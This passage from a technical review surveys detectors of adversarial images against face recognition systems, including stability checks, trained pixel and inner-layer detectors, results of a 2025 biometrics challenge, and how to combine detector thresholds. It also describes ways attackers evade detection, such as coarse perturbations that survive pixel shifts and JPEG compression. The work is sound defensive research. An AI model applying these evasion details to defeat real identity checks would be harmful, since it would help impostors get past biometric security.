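The perturbation alone can shift the crop. Running MTCNN again on the altered portraits produced crops that overlapped the old ones by 93% to 94%. For the LowKey attack, this small shift raised the average similarity between an altered portrait and its original from −0.58 to −0.30, undoing part of the attack.

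The method used to shrink the crop mattered much less. Croft and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour, bilinear, bicubic and area interpolation, and most similarity scores hardly changed. The exception was a momentum attack computed with nearest-neighbour shrinking, which keeps one pixel from each small area and discards the rest. When the altered portraits were shrunk with the other three methods, they scored 0.99 against their originals, so the attack had practically no effect. This is probably because the attack had changed only the pixels that nearest-neighbour shrinking keeps, and the other methods mixed these with their unaltered neighbours.

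Croft and colleagues left landmark alignment out of their experiment, but Parlayıcı and colleagues included it. When they replaced MTCNN with RetinaFace, the success of their two main attacks changed by less than two points, as the derivation predicts. A second face detector is therefore a weak test in a system that aligns faces by their landmarks.

### A shift of half a pixel

Parlayıcı and colleagues also isolated the effect of the sampling positions. They took 200 photographs altered for dodging with the momentum-based variant of FGSM and shrank each from 256 pixels wide to the network's input size. They then repeated the resizing with every sampling position shifted by a fraction of an output pixel, leaving the scale and content unchanged. Half an output pixel is about 1.1 pixels of the original. The table gives the share of photographs that still escaped a match.

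| Target network | No shift | Quarter pixel | Half pixel | Rotation by 1° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 66.0% | 28.0% | 10.5% | 34.5% |
| IRSE50 | 47.5% | 13.5% | 3.0% | 14.0% |
| MobileFace | 57.5% | 22.5% | 5.5% | 21.5% |
| FaceNet | 47.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 39.5% |

The half-pixel shift reduced the attack's success by 55.5 points on IR152 but only 11 on FaceNet. FaceNet takes a larger input than the other three networks, so it was already sampling the photographs at different positions from those sampled by the surrogates used to compute the attack.

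A second attack lost at most 3.5 points on any network. It concentrates its perturbation on the face, with 70% of its energy in coarse patterns, whereas the momentum attack had 72% of its energy in fine detail.

To test whether coarseness explained the difference, the researchers computed the momentum attack's perturbation at a lower resolution and then enlarged it. At full resolution, the half-pixel shift lowered this attack's success rate by an average of 30.0 points across the four networks. The drop was only 4.5 points at half resolution and 1.2 at a quarter. The attack also succeeded slightly more often at half resolution than at full resolution, 62.9% of the time against 59.3%. An attacker can therefore make this attack almost immune to small shifts without lowering its success rate.

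JPEG compression, the best filter in Mahmoudifar's test, also did little against the coarse attack. Lowering the quality from 100 to 50 reduced the momentum attack's success from 55.9% to 35.5%, but the coarse attack's only from 93.2% to 92.9%. A success rate measures only whether the score crosses the threshold, so the coarse perturbation might still move the embedding enough to be detected. Parlayıcı and colleagues object to success rates for a similar reason. As the perturbation budget rose from 8 to 32 brightness steps, the loss of success caused by a realistic front end varied by a factor of eight, while the change in cosine similarity varied by a factor of only 1.3.

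The shift results probably overstate what a detector would gain, because alignment already resamples the photograph. Switching from resizing whole photographs to aligning and cropping them cut the momentum attack's success from 54.8% to 24.4%. The altered photographs that still fool a real system do so after one resampling, so a second resampling is likely to expose fewer of them.

TIP-IM, an attack computed directly on aligned crops, succeeded 42.9% of the time on such crops and 17.8% on whole photographs. Its perturbation fits the sampling positions of the aligned crop, so a detector has to shift the crop after alignment to disturb the perturbation.

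### Match thresholds for transformed images

A detector that checks whether the match decision changes also needs a match threshold suited to the transformed picture. The copied thresholds that Parlayıcı and colleagues examined suit aligned crops but are too low for whole photographs. Whole photographs share backgrounds and framing, so the network gives different people higher similarity scores. For MobileFace, the correct threshold was 0.288 on aligned crops and 0.402 on whole photographs.

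A threshold that is too low makes impersonation look easier and dodging look harder than they are. When Parlayıcı and colleagues corrected the threshold, the measured success rates of two published impersonation attacks fell from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%.

Mild filters on aligned crops shift the scores much less. In Mahmoudifar's test, JPEG compression moved the average different-person score only from −0.009 to −0.005, and the original threshold still worked. Stronger transformations may need their own threshold, set using transformed clean crops.

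### Combining nine transformations

Besides the four affine transformations, Liu and colleagues tested pixel filters, added noise and mirror images on their ImageNet classifier.

| Transformation | Carlini–Wagner caught | FGSM caught | Iterated FGSM caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 100% | 68% | 56% | 18% |
| Median filter | 99% | 77% | 53% | 12% |
| Maximum filter | 96% | 71% | 88% | 21% |
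| 4-bit colour | 100% | 41% | 9% | 33% |
| Removal of the finest patterns | 98% | 84% | 13% | 8% |
| Added Gaussian noise | 98% | 45% | 44% | 29% |
| Left–right mirror image | 99% | 80% | 41% | 12% |
| Upside-down mirror image | 93% | 77% | 65% | 43% |

The maximum filter, which replaces each pixel with the brightest value nearby, detected more iterated attacks than any other transformation except the minimum filter, but it also flagged a fifth of the clean images. Turning images upside down caused even more false alarms, presumably because the classifier's training data contained few upside-down objects.

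The strangest result was for 4-bit colour, which flagged 33% of the clean images but only 9% of the iterated FGSM images, so the attacked images were more stable. An iterated attack can push the probability of the wrong label so close to 1 that a slight disturbance hardly changes it. Face embeddings do not saturate this way, so the reversal may not occur in face recognition.

Liu and colleagues concluded that no single transformation was reliable, and built a detector called AdvJudge that uses nine. For each image, it measures how much the classifier's probabilities change under added noise, a maximum filter, 6-bit colour, removal of the finest patterns, a one-pixel shift, left–right mirroring, a 10° rotation, a shear and a slight enlargement. A small neural network then uses the nine measurements to classify the image as clean or adversarial. The researchers trained it on 1,440 clean and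 1,440 adversarial images and tested it on 360 of each.

AdvJudge caught 94% of the adversarial images, and 92% of the images it flagged were adversarial. The maximum filter alone caught 83%, and 85% of the images it flagged were adversarial. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, rose from 0.83 for the best single transformation to 0.92 for AdvJudge. The chance of ranking a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one rose from 90% to 97%.

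These figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 8%. If only one image in a thousand were adversarial, about 1% of the flagged images would actually be adversarial, instead of 92%.

The gain comes partly from how AdvJudge combines the scores. Xu and colleagues kept only the largest score, so any movement counted as a sign of attack. On ImageNet, this raised the detection rate from 82% for the best single squeezer to 86%. Bahat and colleagues tried both the largest score and the average, but neither did much better than a single transformation, which already left little room for improvement.

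AdvJudge can learn to treat movement under some transformations as evidence that an image is clean. Liu and colleagues examined which scores influenced the verdict and found that movement under added noise had this effect. As a result, AdvJudge missed one Carlini–Wagner image, in which a large movement under noise outweighed the evidence from the shift and the mirror image that it was adversarial.

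AdvJudge was trained and tested on the same three attacks, so its results do not show how well it would detect others. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) covered a wider range of attacks: FGSM, PGD, stickers, geometric distortions, and changes of texture or context. Its detector measures instability under random flips, affine changes, blur, JPEG compression, brightness changes and blanked-out patches. It reached 90.7% accuracy on small general photographs, but it was also trained on every kind of attack in the test.

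## Detectors trained to recognise adversarial faces

Liu and colleagues chose AdvJudge's nine transformations themselves and trained a small network to weigh them. Designers can also let training determine which evidence the detector uses. They train a network to separate faces labelled clean from faces labelled adversarial, without specifying any transformations. The network's input can be the pixels of the face or the intermediate values that the recogniser computes before the embedding. Some designers train on ordinary faces that they have artificially perturbed instead of real attacks.

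Researchers usually rate these detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one. AdvJudge reached an AUC of 97%, which researchers often write as 0.97. AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, so it does not give the missed-attack rate at the one threshold a working system would use.

### Reading the pixels

A pixel detector takes the face crop as input and outputs the probability that the crop is adversarial. It does not use the recogniser, so a buyer can place it in front of a commercial system whose internals are secret. During training it learns to detect the traces that attacks leave in an image, such as noise that cameras do not normally produce. Kilany and Mahfouz list an early example from 2017, a two-class network that Gong and colleagues built to detect FGSM and similar attacks on digits and other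 small images.

Different attacks leave different traces, which is a problem for trained detectors. *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2023) trained a standard image network, XceptionNet, on clean portraits and the output of a single attack, then tested it on 1,000 faces from each of five attacks, with a perturbation budget of 5 brightness steps. DIM and TIM are iterated gradient attacks designed to transfer between networks. DIM resizes and pads the picture at random before each step, while TIM smooths the gradient so that the perturbation still works when the picture shifts. AdvMakeup uses a generative network to add make-up. The table gives the share of adversarial faces caught.

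| Trained on | FGSM | PGD | DIM | TIM | AdvMakeup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 49.2% | 0% |
| PGD | 99.4% | 100% | 99.7% | 6.8% | 0% |
| DIM | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 2.2% | 0% |
| TIM | 71.3% | 85.8% | 79.5% | 93.2% | 0% |
| AdvMakeup | 22.1% | 19.9% | 19.5% | 23.2% | 98.5% |

Detectors trained on any one of FGSM, PGD or DIM also caught the other two, because all three leave fine noise. TIM's smoothing makes the perturbation coarser, and the detector trained on PGD missed 93% of TIM attacks. The detector trained on TIM did better on the fine-noise attacks than the detectors trained on those attacks did on TIM. None of the detectors trained on gradient attacks caught any make-up attacks. The detector trained on make-up flagged about a fifth of the gradient attacks, but the experiment gives no false-alarm rates, so it may flag clean faces about as often.

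Studies of general photographs have also found that detectors can struggle with attacks they were not trained on. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) trains detectors on one adversarial patch, a small printed-looking pattern placed on the image, and tests them on other patches. It reports that most of the networks fine-tuned in earlier work perform poorly on this test. *FeatureLens* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by giving a small classifier measured image features instead of raw pixels. It tests the classifier in 16 combinations where the test attacks differ from the training attack, and reports large gains over earlier detectors.

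### Reading the recogniser's inner layers

A face recognition network processes an image in layers, each computing new numbers from the previous layer's. In an impersonation attack, the altered image is almost identical to the attacker's original photograph, yet its embedding is close to the target's. The numbers for the two images must therefore diverge somewhere within the network, and an inner-layer detector checks for signs of this divergence.

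An early version for faces comes from Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018), in *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*. They ran 40,000 clean portraits through the recogniser VGG-Face and averaged the output of each of its 20 intermediate layers. For a new image, they measured how far each layer's output a lies from that layer's average m:

|a₁ − m₁| / (|a₁| + |m₁|) + |a₂ − m₂| / (|a₂| + |m₂|) + …

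The division stops a few large values from dominating the sum. Each image yields 20 distances. A support vector machine, a classifier that finds a boundary between two groups, uses these distances to label the image. The researchers trained it on 10,000 clean and 10,000 distorted portraits.

The five distortions were crude. One drew black lines across the face, one flipped the most significant bits of random pixels, and the other three covered the eyes, the forehead and brows, or the beard area. The detector was tested on two other collections of photographs, half of them distorted. It labelled 99.7% to 99.9% of images correctly in one collection and 84% to 87% in the other. With a smaller recogniser, LightCNN, accuracy ranged from 68% to 93%. Training and testing used the same distortions, so these results do not show how well the detector would recognise a new one.

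Most of the information came from very few layers. Using only the most useful distance, the VGG-Face detector still averaged 95.8% on the first collection and 79.3% on the second. Very bright, very dark and poor-quality photographs caused false alarms, as expected of a detector that measures distance from an average portrait.

*Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (Massoli, Carrara and colleagues, 2021) replaced the single average with 500 reference points per layer, one for each person in the collection. The recogniser has 16 suitable layers, so each image becomes a table of 16 × 500 distances. The best detector used an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence in order, to track these distances from layer to layer. A clean photograph of Alice should move steadily closer to Alice's reference points, whereas an impersonation may change direction partway through the layers.

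Massoli and colleagues trained the detector on three attacks against a version of the recogniser that classified faces as one of 500 people. They then tested it on a new attack, which moves a face's embedding towards another person's. The AUC was 0.97 when the attacker had chosen whom to resemble, but only 0.67 to 0.70 when any other person would do. They suggest that an attack without a chosen target stops at the nearest wrong person, so the activations in the inner layers barely change.

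The new attack is the more relevant test for a system that compares embeddings. When it targeted a chosen person, about 93% of the altered photographs scored above the match threshold against that person, compared with 35% for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which targeted only the wrong name. About 81% of the harder-to-detect images also matched a photograph of the person they were misidentified as.

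According to Kilany and Mahfouz, detectors of this sort have worked for faces only when the set of people was small and stayed the same in training and testing. Massoli's detector, for example, was trained and tested on the same 500 people. This also makes such detectors difficult to deploy at a passport gate, where new people arrive all day.

### Inconsistent layers, without attack examples

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, built an inner-layer detector that needs only clean images for training. They tested it on general photographs, not faces. They assumed that an attack's effect grows abruptly at one or a few layers rather than evenly. Across 12 combinations of image collection and network, they checked whether any layer amplified a change beyond a limit set from harmless edits. This happened for 87.5% of attacked images and 3.6% of images they had only cropped,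 mirrored or made noisy.

One half of the detector checks whether the layers agree with each other. For each of the later layers k, a small network Rₖ learns to reconstruct that layer's output zₖ from the output of the last layer, z_L. The error is

eₖ(x) = ‖zₖ(x) − Rₖ(z_L(x))‖²

On clean images, the errors are fairly even across layers, while several attacks produce large peaks in one or two layers. The score therefore rises with both the average error and how concentrated it is in a few layers.

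The other half is a stability check that applies learned transformations to the image and divides the change in the classifier's output by the change in its inner layers. Training adjusts the transformations so that the classifier's output stays stable on clean images. Mekala and colleagues instead picked rotations and shifts by hand.

To combine the two halves, the detector measures how many standard deviations each score lies from the middle of the clean images' scores, then adds the squares. Squaring makes unusually low scores count as suspicious too. This could help detect images that are too stable, like the iterated FGSM images that moved less than clean ones when Liu and colleagues reduced the colour depth.

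On ImageNet, the combined AUC was 0.976 for FGSM, 0.9999 for PGD and 0.912 for Carlini–Wagner. The stability half alone scored higher on Carlini–Wagner, at 0.941, so combining the scores did not always help. The layer-agreement half could be adapted to a face recogniser with little change. The stability half uses the probabilities of a fixed list of labels, so it would have to be redesigned to use embeddings or match scores.

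### Training on disturbed real faces

Wang, Xian and colleagues wanted a detector that reads only pixels but does not depend on a list of known attacks. They took a collection of real faces, left half of them alone and disturbed the other half, then trained XceptionNet to tell the halves apart. The disturbances imitate three kinds of trace:

- Point-wise noise moves each pixel in a random direction, like the fine noise of FGSM and PGD.
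- Block-wise noise moves small neighbourhoods of pixels together, like the smoother noise of TIM.
- Patches of gradually changing colour, placed around detailed areas such as the eyes and mouth, imitate the flaws of attacks that use generative networks.

The detector divides the face into a 7 × 7 grid of regions, scores each region, and keeps the most suspicious score. Averaging the scores would let 48 clean regions dilute the evidence from one small patch. Training also includes artificial outliers so that the detector learns a tighter boundary around real faces. These outliers are points that lie unusually far from the real faces in the network's internal representation.

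The table gives AUCs on CelebA-HQ, a collection of high-resolution portraits. For comparison, the top row shows the same design trained on FGSM images instead of disturbed faces. The rows for a single disturbance use a plain XceptionNet. TIP-IM is a gradient attack made for faces, and AMT-GAN transfers make-up from another picture.

| Trained on | FGSM | TIM | TIP-IM | AdvMakeup | AMT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
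| FGSM images | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Point-wise noise only | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Block-wise noise only | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Colour patches only | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| All three disturbances | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Training on point-wise noise alone gives almost the same results as training on FGSM, which supports the idea that a detector learns only the texture of the noise. Each added disturbance extends the range of attacks the detector recognises. Using the most suspicious region instead of an ordinary average helps most against make-up attacks, raising the AUC for AMT-GAN from 0.82 to 0.90. The artificial outliers add at most 0.015 to the AUC.

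The network was not trained on these attacks, but its designers chose the three disturbances after studying how existing attacks alter a face, so the results are weaker evidence about attacks not yet invented. The test images were also weak as attacks. Wang, Xian and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed at the budget of 5 brightness steps. However, they found that detectors trained on faint FGSM perturbations recognise stronger ones, so effective attacks of the same kind may be easier to catch. They also report that what the detector learns transfers poorly to other kinds of image.

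### The 2025 challenge

Each of these teams chose its own attacks and photographs, which makes their results hard to compare. Tremoço and colleagues ran a competition for the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics that gave all entrants the same attacks and photographs. Besides the contest for robust recognisers, it had a detection track, in which a program had to label each face clean or adversarial.

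The organisers supplied clean faces from the CelebA and LFW datasets, along with versions altered by ten attacks. Five were iterative variants of FGSM (IFGSM, MIFGSM, DI2FGSM, TI-FGSM and PI-FGSM). Three others, Carlini–Wagner, L-BFGS and DeepFool, search for the smallest perturbation that fools the model. JSMA changes only the most influential pixels, and an evolutionary attack uses trial and error without gradients.

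Entrants did not see the test set, which contained good-quality portraits like those in visa applications. The test set included four attacks: the gradient attacks SI-FGSM and PI-FGSM, a grid of black lines, and manipulation of the most significant bits. In one passage, Tremoço and colleagues call the test attacks unseen, but PI-FGSM was also in the training data, so only three were new. Ten teams or individuals asked for the data, and the organisers published the five best submissions.

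| Submission | Missed-attack rate | False-alarm rate | F1 | AUC | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.19% | 3.47% | 0.967 | 0.9995 | 7 |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16% | 16.98% | 0.860 | 0.9992 | 12 |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 0.950 | 0.9888 | 12 |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 0.871 | 0.9967 | 13 |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.4661 | 16 |

The organisers ranked the entries on each of the four measures and added up the ranks. The entry with the lowest total won. Oddly, this method gave SaeidUCC first place for fewest false alarms because it labelled every image clean.

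The winning detector, PerturbationNet, is a small pixel network built to pick up fine detail. Its designers at the University of Bologna and the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia did not train it on a plain choice between clean and adversarial. They gave it eleven classes, one for clean faces and one for each training attack, and added up the scores of the ten attack classes:

P(adversarial) = P(attack 1) + P(attack 2) + … + P(attack 10)

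A network trained this way has to learn what distinguishes the attacks from each other, so it can't rely on one feature they share. It can detect an unfamiliar attack that doesn't closely resemble any one class, as long as the attack classes together receive most of the score. Tremoço and colleagues think this design, together with mild variation of the training images, probably explains why the detector won, but they report no results for a version without the design.

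BioLab-1 is the same network with a different number of training rounds and a different threshold. Its AUC is almost identical to the winner's, but it flags nearly five times as many clean faces to catch another 0.03% of attacks. Most of the gap between first and second place therefore comes from the threshold.

### Transformed copies as input

The third-placed detector, from Team-Roma, combines a trained network with the filters used in stability checks. A standard 18-layer network receives the original face, copies compressed at several JPEG qualities, a greyscale copy, and copies altered by morphological operations, a family that includes Liu's maximum filter. The network compares these images without using the recogniser and learns which differences matter.

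It raised by far the fewest false alarms of the four working detectors. Its AUC was 0.989 overall but only 0.773 on faces behind a grid of black lines, where PerturbationNet and Polish Samurai's detector both stayed above 0.93.

An average hides such a weakness when the attack is rare in the test. The overall AUC is the mean of the AUCs for the separate attacks, weighted by their numbers of images. Suppose grids made up a share w of the adversarial images and Team-Roma's detector was perfect on everything else. Then

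0.9888 = 1 − w · (1 − 0.7730)

which gives w = 4.9%. If the detector was less than perfect elsewhere, the share must have been smaller still. The organisers' own counts point the same way. They made 44,000 dodging images with four methods and 220,000 impersonations with the two gradient methods. If the dodging images were evenly divided, 11,000 of the 264,000 had grids, or 4.2%.

Team-Roma's detector missed 8.73% of attacks. Grids made up only 4.2% of attacks, so they could account for less than half of the misses even if the detector had missed every grid. Tremoço and colleagues blame the grids, but most of the misses must have come from other attacks, probably because the team set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms.

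The winner's overall missed-attack rate of 0.19% would likewise correspond to missing about 4.6% of the grids if all the attacks it missed were grids. The organisers took the missed-attack rate from an international standard that, for this reason, requires a separate figure for each kind of attack, but they published only pooled figures.

### What the challenge tested

The organisers computed the gradient attacks on ArcFace, a stand-in for recognisers the attacker cannot inspect. The attacks that draw lines or flip bits need no recogniser. None of the attacks was designed to evade the submitted detectors, so the winner's 0.19% applies to attackers who do not try to evade detection.

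In the resilience track, each recogniser's score was (1 − e) · (1 − a), where e is the equal error rate under attack (the rate at which false acceptances and false rejections are equal) and a is the share of attacks that succeed. The winning FaceNet model, which blurred its input, scored 0.51, ahead of two entries at 0.42 and one at 0.24. Blur may explain only part of this lead, because the winner's equal error rate on clean faces was 4.1%, against 12.9% or more for the others, and nobody tested it without blur. The runner-up used a network to remove noise before recognition, and PI-FGSM dodging attacks succeeded against it 28% of the time, compared with 41% for the winner.

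Biometric Update's *Youverse-run challenge shows biometrics vulnerable to certain low-tech attacks* (2025) reported that grids and bit manipulation consistently defeated the systems. This is true of the recognisers, but the best detectors caught nearly all the bit manipulation and handled the grids fairly well. That supports putting a detector in front of a recogniser, even one with its own defence. The organisers also released their data and attack software, so researchers can test later detectors on the same attacks.

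A larger competition that year required entrants to build one detector for masks, printouts and digital forgeries. The Face Anti-Spoofing Workshop (2025), which organised it, counts adversarial images among the digital forgeries. *UniAttackData Unified Physical Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2025) describes the competition's data, which include 54 types of simulated attack for each of 2,875 people. The competition drew 137 teams, 12 of which reached the final.

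### Trained detectors and stability checks compared

| Detector | Attack examples for training | Access to the recogniser | Extra work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability check | none, if clean images set the threshold | output only | one recogniser run per transformed copy |
| Pixel detector | many, of several kinds | none | one run of a separate network |
| Inner-layer detector | many, except in Yun's design | all inner layers | distances or small networks |
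| Detector trained on disturbed faces | none | none | one run of a separate network |

When an operator replaces the recogniser, a detector that works independently of it can stay in place. The operator has to refit an inner-layer detector and set new thresholds for a stability check.

The computing resources a detector needs depend more on its design than on the family it belongs to. Mekala's detector runs the classifier on 60 transformed copies for each kind of transformation, while Goswami's takes 20 distances from a run the recogniser already makes. Yun and colleagues' detector adds about 1.5 times as many parameters as the small classifier it protects. A competing detector that compares transformed copies using a separate pretrained network adds almost 12 times as many.

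In one of the few direct comparisons on faces, Goswami and colleagues tested their inner-layer detector and an earlier check, which smooths the image and reduces its colours, on the same photographs. On the collection where their detector reached at least 99.7%, the earlier check reached 78% to 88%. Most of these distortions were black lines or bars, which smoothing does not remove, so the comparison favoured the trained detector. The trained detector also did better on two attacks that add faint noise, by at least 11% in all but one case, where the margin was just over 3%.

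A stability check is easier to explain to the person it stops. An operator can say that blurring the photograph lowered its match score from 0.55 to 0.38, and can repeat the test. A pixel network gives only a probability, though PerturbationNet can also name the training attack that an image most resembles. That name will be wrong if the attack is new. Goswami's distances are easier to explain than a probability but harder than a stability check, because they identify the layer with unusual output but not what in the picture caused it.

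The two approaches also miss different attacks. A trained detector fails when the traces are unfamiliar, even if a slight blur would undo the attack, while a stability check fails when the embedding barely moves, however visible the alteration. A grid of black lines can defeat both, but only the trained detector can be fixed simply, by adding grids to its training data. Goswami's detector, whose training data included grids, labelled at least 84% of images correctly in the grid test with VGG-Face.

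Changes in ordinary photographs can make either kind of detector less reliable. A new camera may add noise that resembles an attack, or produce pictures whose embeddings are less stable. Yun and colleagues found that a threshold set on clean images from one source could flag far too many from another. After they reset it using clean images from the new source, the false-alarm rate returned to between 4.5% and 5.4% in all five cases they tried, against a target of 5%.

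## Putting the stages together and setting their thresholds

A stability check and a trained detector miss different attacks, so a system can benefit from running both. Together they still cover only part of the path from a person's face to a match decision. The table lists the stages of a full pipeline in order.

| Stage | Receives | Passes on | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask and printout check | live camera images | images that seem to show a real face | altered or injected images of a real face |
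| Injection check | details of the device and video stream | a stream that seems to come from a physical camera | masks and printouts held up to a real camera |
| File check | an image file | pixels from a file of the expected format and size | perturbations saved in an ordinary file |
| Front end | the whole picture | an aligned crop | alterations that leave the face easy to find |
| Stability check | the crop | stability scores and an embedding | alterations that survive the transformations |
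| Trained detector | the crop or the recogniser's inner layers | a probability of attack | attacks with unfamiliar traces |
| Recognition | the embedding and the enrolled embeddings | a match score or search result | any image that produces the right embedding |
| Response | all the scores | accept, reject, ask for a new image, or send to a person | anything that every earlier stage missed |

Masks and injected video need separate checks because they leave different evidence. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025) describes masks made by printing a victim's face on stretchable nylon cloth. In a mask attack, the camera and the file are genuine and only the face is false. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a video straight to the software, for instance through a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a webcam. *Virtual camera detection*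 (2025) treats detecting these programs as a separate task. The injected video may show a real face, so a mask check would not catch it.

Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *t-EER* that the ISO/IEC standard for mask checks leaves out attacks injected after the sensor, a serious gap when people use their own phones. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) studies attacks that fit neither category. They interfere with the capture process itself, so they aren't injected after the sensor, and they fall outside the standard's definition because nobody presents a false face.

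An upload form has no camera to check, so its pipeline starts with the file. The stability check and the trained detector can run in parallel, since neither uses the other's result. The stability check computes the embedding of the untransformed crop, so the recognition stage can reuse it.

### Ways to combine the verdicts

Suppose two detectors have missed-attack rates m₁ and m₂ and false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂. If their errors are independent, the combined rates follow by multiplication. The last two columns show the formulas applied to the winner and the third-placed detector in the 2025 challenge.

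| Rule | Missed-attack rate | False-alarm rate | Missed, example | False alarms, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either may flag | m₁ · m₂ | 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) | 0.02% | 3.9% |
| Both must flag | 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) | f₁ · f₂ | 8.9% | 0.015% |

The first rule suits detectors that each work best on one kind of attack, but its false alarms accumulate with every detector added, as they did over Mekala's 60 comparisons. The second suits detectors that respond to the same attacks but raise false alarms on different clean images.

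A weighted score uses more of the evidence, because a very suspicious result from one detector can outweigh a mildly reassuring one from another. If the detectors are independent, the best method is to work out, for each detector, how much more common its score is among attacks than among clean images, and add the logarithms of these ratios. The system flags the image when the sum exceeds

log( (1 − a) / a )

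where a is the share of attacks among all images and both kinds of error cost the same. If one image in 10,000 is an attack, the combined evidence has to favour an attack by about 10,000 to 1. If a missed attack costs as much as 1,000 false alarms, 10 to 1 is enough. The drawback is practical. Kinnunen and colleagues note that fitting a combined score requires both systems' scores for the same inputs, whereas separate suppliers can build two systems that each return a yes or no.

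The fourth option is a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute examines every image and a more compute-intensive one examines only the images that the first flags. A cascade has the same error rates as the "both must flag" rule, because an image that the first detector clears never reaches the second. The first detector therefore needs a very low missed-attack rate, while its false alarms matter less.

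### Adding the recogniser's errors

The recogniser is also in series with the detectors, because the system accepts a person only if the image passes as clean and the face matches. Micheletto, Marcialis and colleagues (2021) worked out the consequences for fingerprints in *Fingerprint recognition with embedded software-based presentation attacks detection*, and Panzino, la Cava and colleagues (2024) adapted them to faces in *Evaluating the Integration of Morph Attack Detection in Automated Face Recognition Systems*. A morph is a blend of two people's faces that can match both. For a detector with rates m and f:

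- honest users rejected: 1 − (1 − f)(1 − false-rejection rate)
- strangers accepted: (1 − f) · false-acceptance rate
- impersonation attacks accepted: m · (share of attacks that fool the recogniser)

If a detector falsely flags 3.47% of clean images and a recogniser rejects 1% of honest users, a system that uses both will reject 4.4% of honest users, assuming the two stages' errors are independent. Under that assumption, the rate is the same whichever stage runs first.

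Adding a detector can make the system worse. When Micheletto and colleagues set theirs to miss only 1% of fake fingerprints, they found it worth using only if fakes made up more than half of all impostors' attempts. Otherwise, the harm from wrongly rejecting honest users outweighed the gain. They suggest relaxing the threshold in that case, or treating the detector's result as a warning.

The best detector in isolation may not be the best one for a given recogniser, because it may excel at catching images that the recogniser would have rejected anyway. Kinnunen and colleagues therefore argue for testing the two together. They compare designs at the pair of thresholds where the rates of rejecting honest users, accepting strangers and accepting attacks are equal. The result does not depend on how common attacks are, which makes it useful for comparing products. An operator choosing thresholds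 for a particular gate still has to consider how often attacks occur.

### Why the stages fail together

Micheletto and colleagues checked the independence assumption by comparing the formulas with measured results. The predicted acceptance rates were off by less than one percentage point on average, and by 1.9 points at worst. Independence is plausible for fingerprints because the detector examines the finger's material while the matcher examines its ridge pattern. Kinnunen and colleagues also defend the assumption by arguing that the two systems perform different tasks.

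That defence is weaker for adversarial faces. Two detectors of altered images perform the same task, and a stability check uses the same network that the attacker is trying to fool. A single attacker can also make several stages fail together. *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (2016) models systems that combine several biometric matchers, and allows for this by not assuming that attacks on different matchers are independent.

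Multiplying the two stages' failure rates can underestimate how many attacks defeat both, as results from the 2025 challenge illustrate. The winning detector missed 0.19% of attacks, and about 31% of attacks succeeded against the winning recogniser, which gives an estimate of 0.06%. But the detectors struggled most with grids of black lines, and Tremoço and colleagues report that grids succeeded against that recogniser 71% of the time. If every attack the detector missed was a grid, 0.13% of attacks would have defeated both stages, more than twice the estimate.

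The error can be much larger with two detectors. Suppose grids make up 4% of attacks, and each detector misses every grid and, independently, 1% of the other attacks. Each then misses about 5% of attacks overall. Multiplying the two miss rates gives an estimate of 0.25% for attacks that get past both, but the true figure is about 4%.

False alarms also overlap, because a dark or blurred photograph can trigger both kinds of detector. This limits the benefit of requiring both to flag an image.

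### What the alarms are worth when attacks are rare

Suppose a system receives a million images, of which 100 are attacks. The table applies the error rates from the challenge.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 100 | 34,700 | 0.3% |
| Third place | 91 | 4,300 | 2% |
| Both must flag, errors independent | 91 | 150 | 38% |
| Both must flag, false alarms overlap fully | 91 | 4,300 | 2% |

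The winner catches about nine more attacks than the third-placed detector but raises 30,400 more false alarms, or roughly 3,600 for each extra attack. That could be a good trade if each alarm only triggers a second photograph. It could be a bad one if an officer has to spend two minutes on each alarm, because the winner's alarms would then take about 1,160 hours to review and the third-placed detector's about 150.

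For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000, about 43 times lower than the third-placed detector's. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same argument about detecting break-ins to computer systems and concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor. Halving the false alarms almost doubles the share of alarms that are real, while catching the last few attacks barely changes it.

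The last two rows show that the same pair of detectors could produce 150 false alarms or 4,300, depending on overlap. Only testing both on the same clean images can show which figure is closer. All these numbers may also be optimistic, because the challenge used good-quality portraits and had no adaptive attacks.

### Choosing a response

When most alarms are false, rejecting everyone who triggers one is hard to justify. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in computer security, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise.

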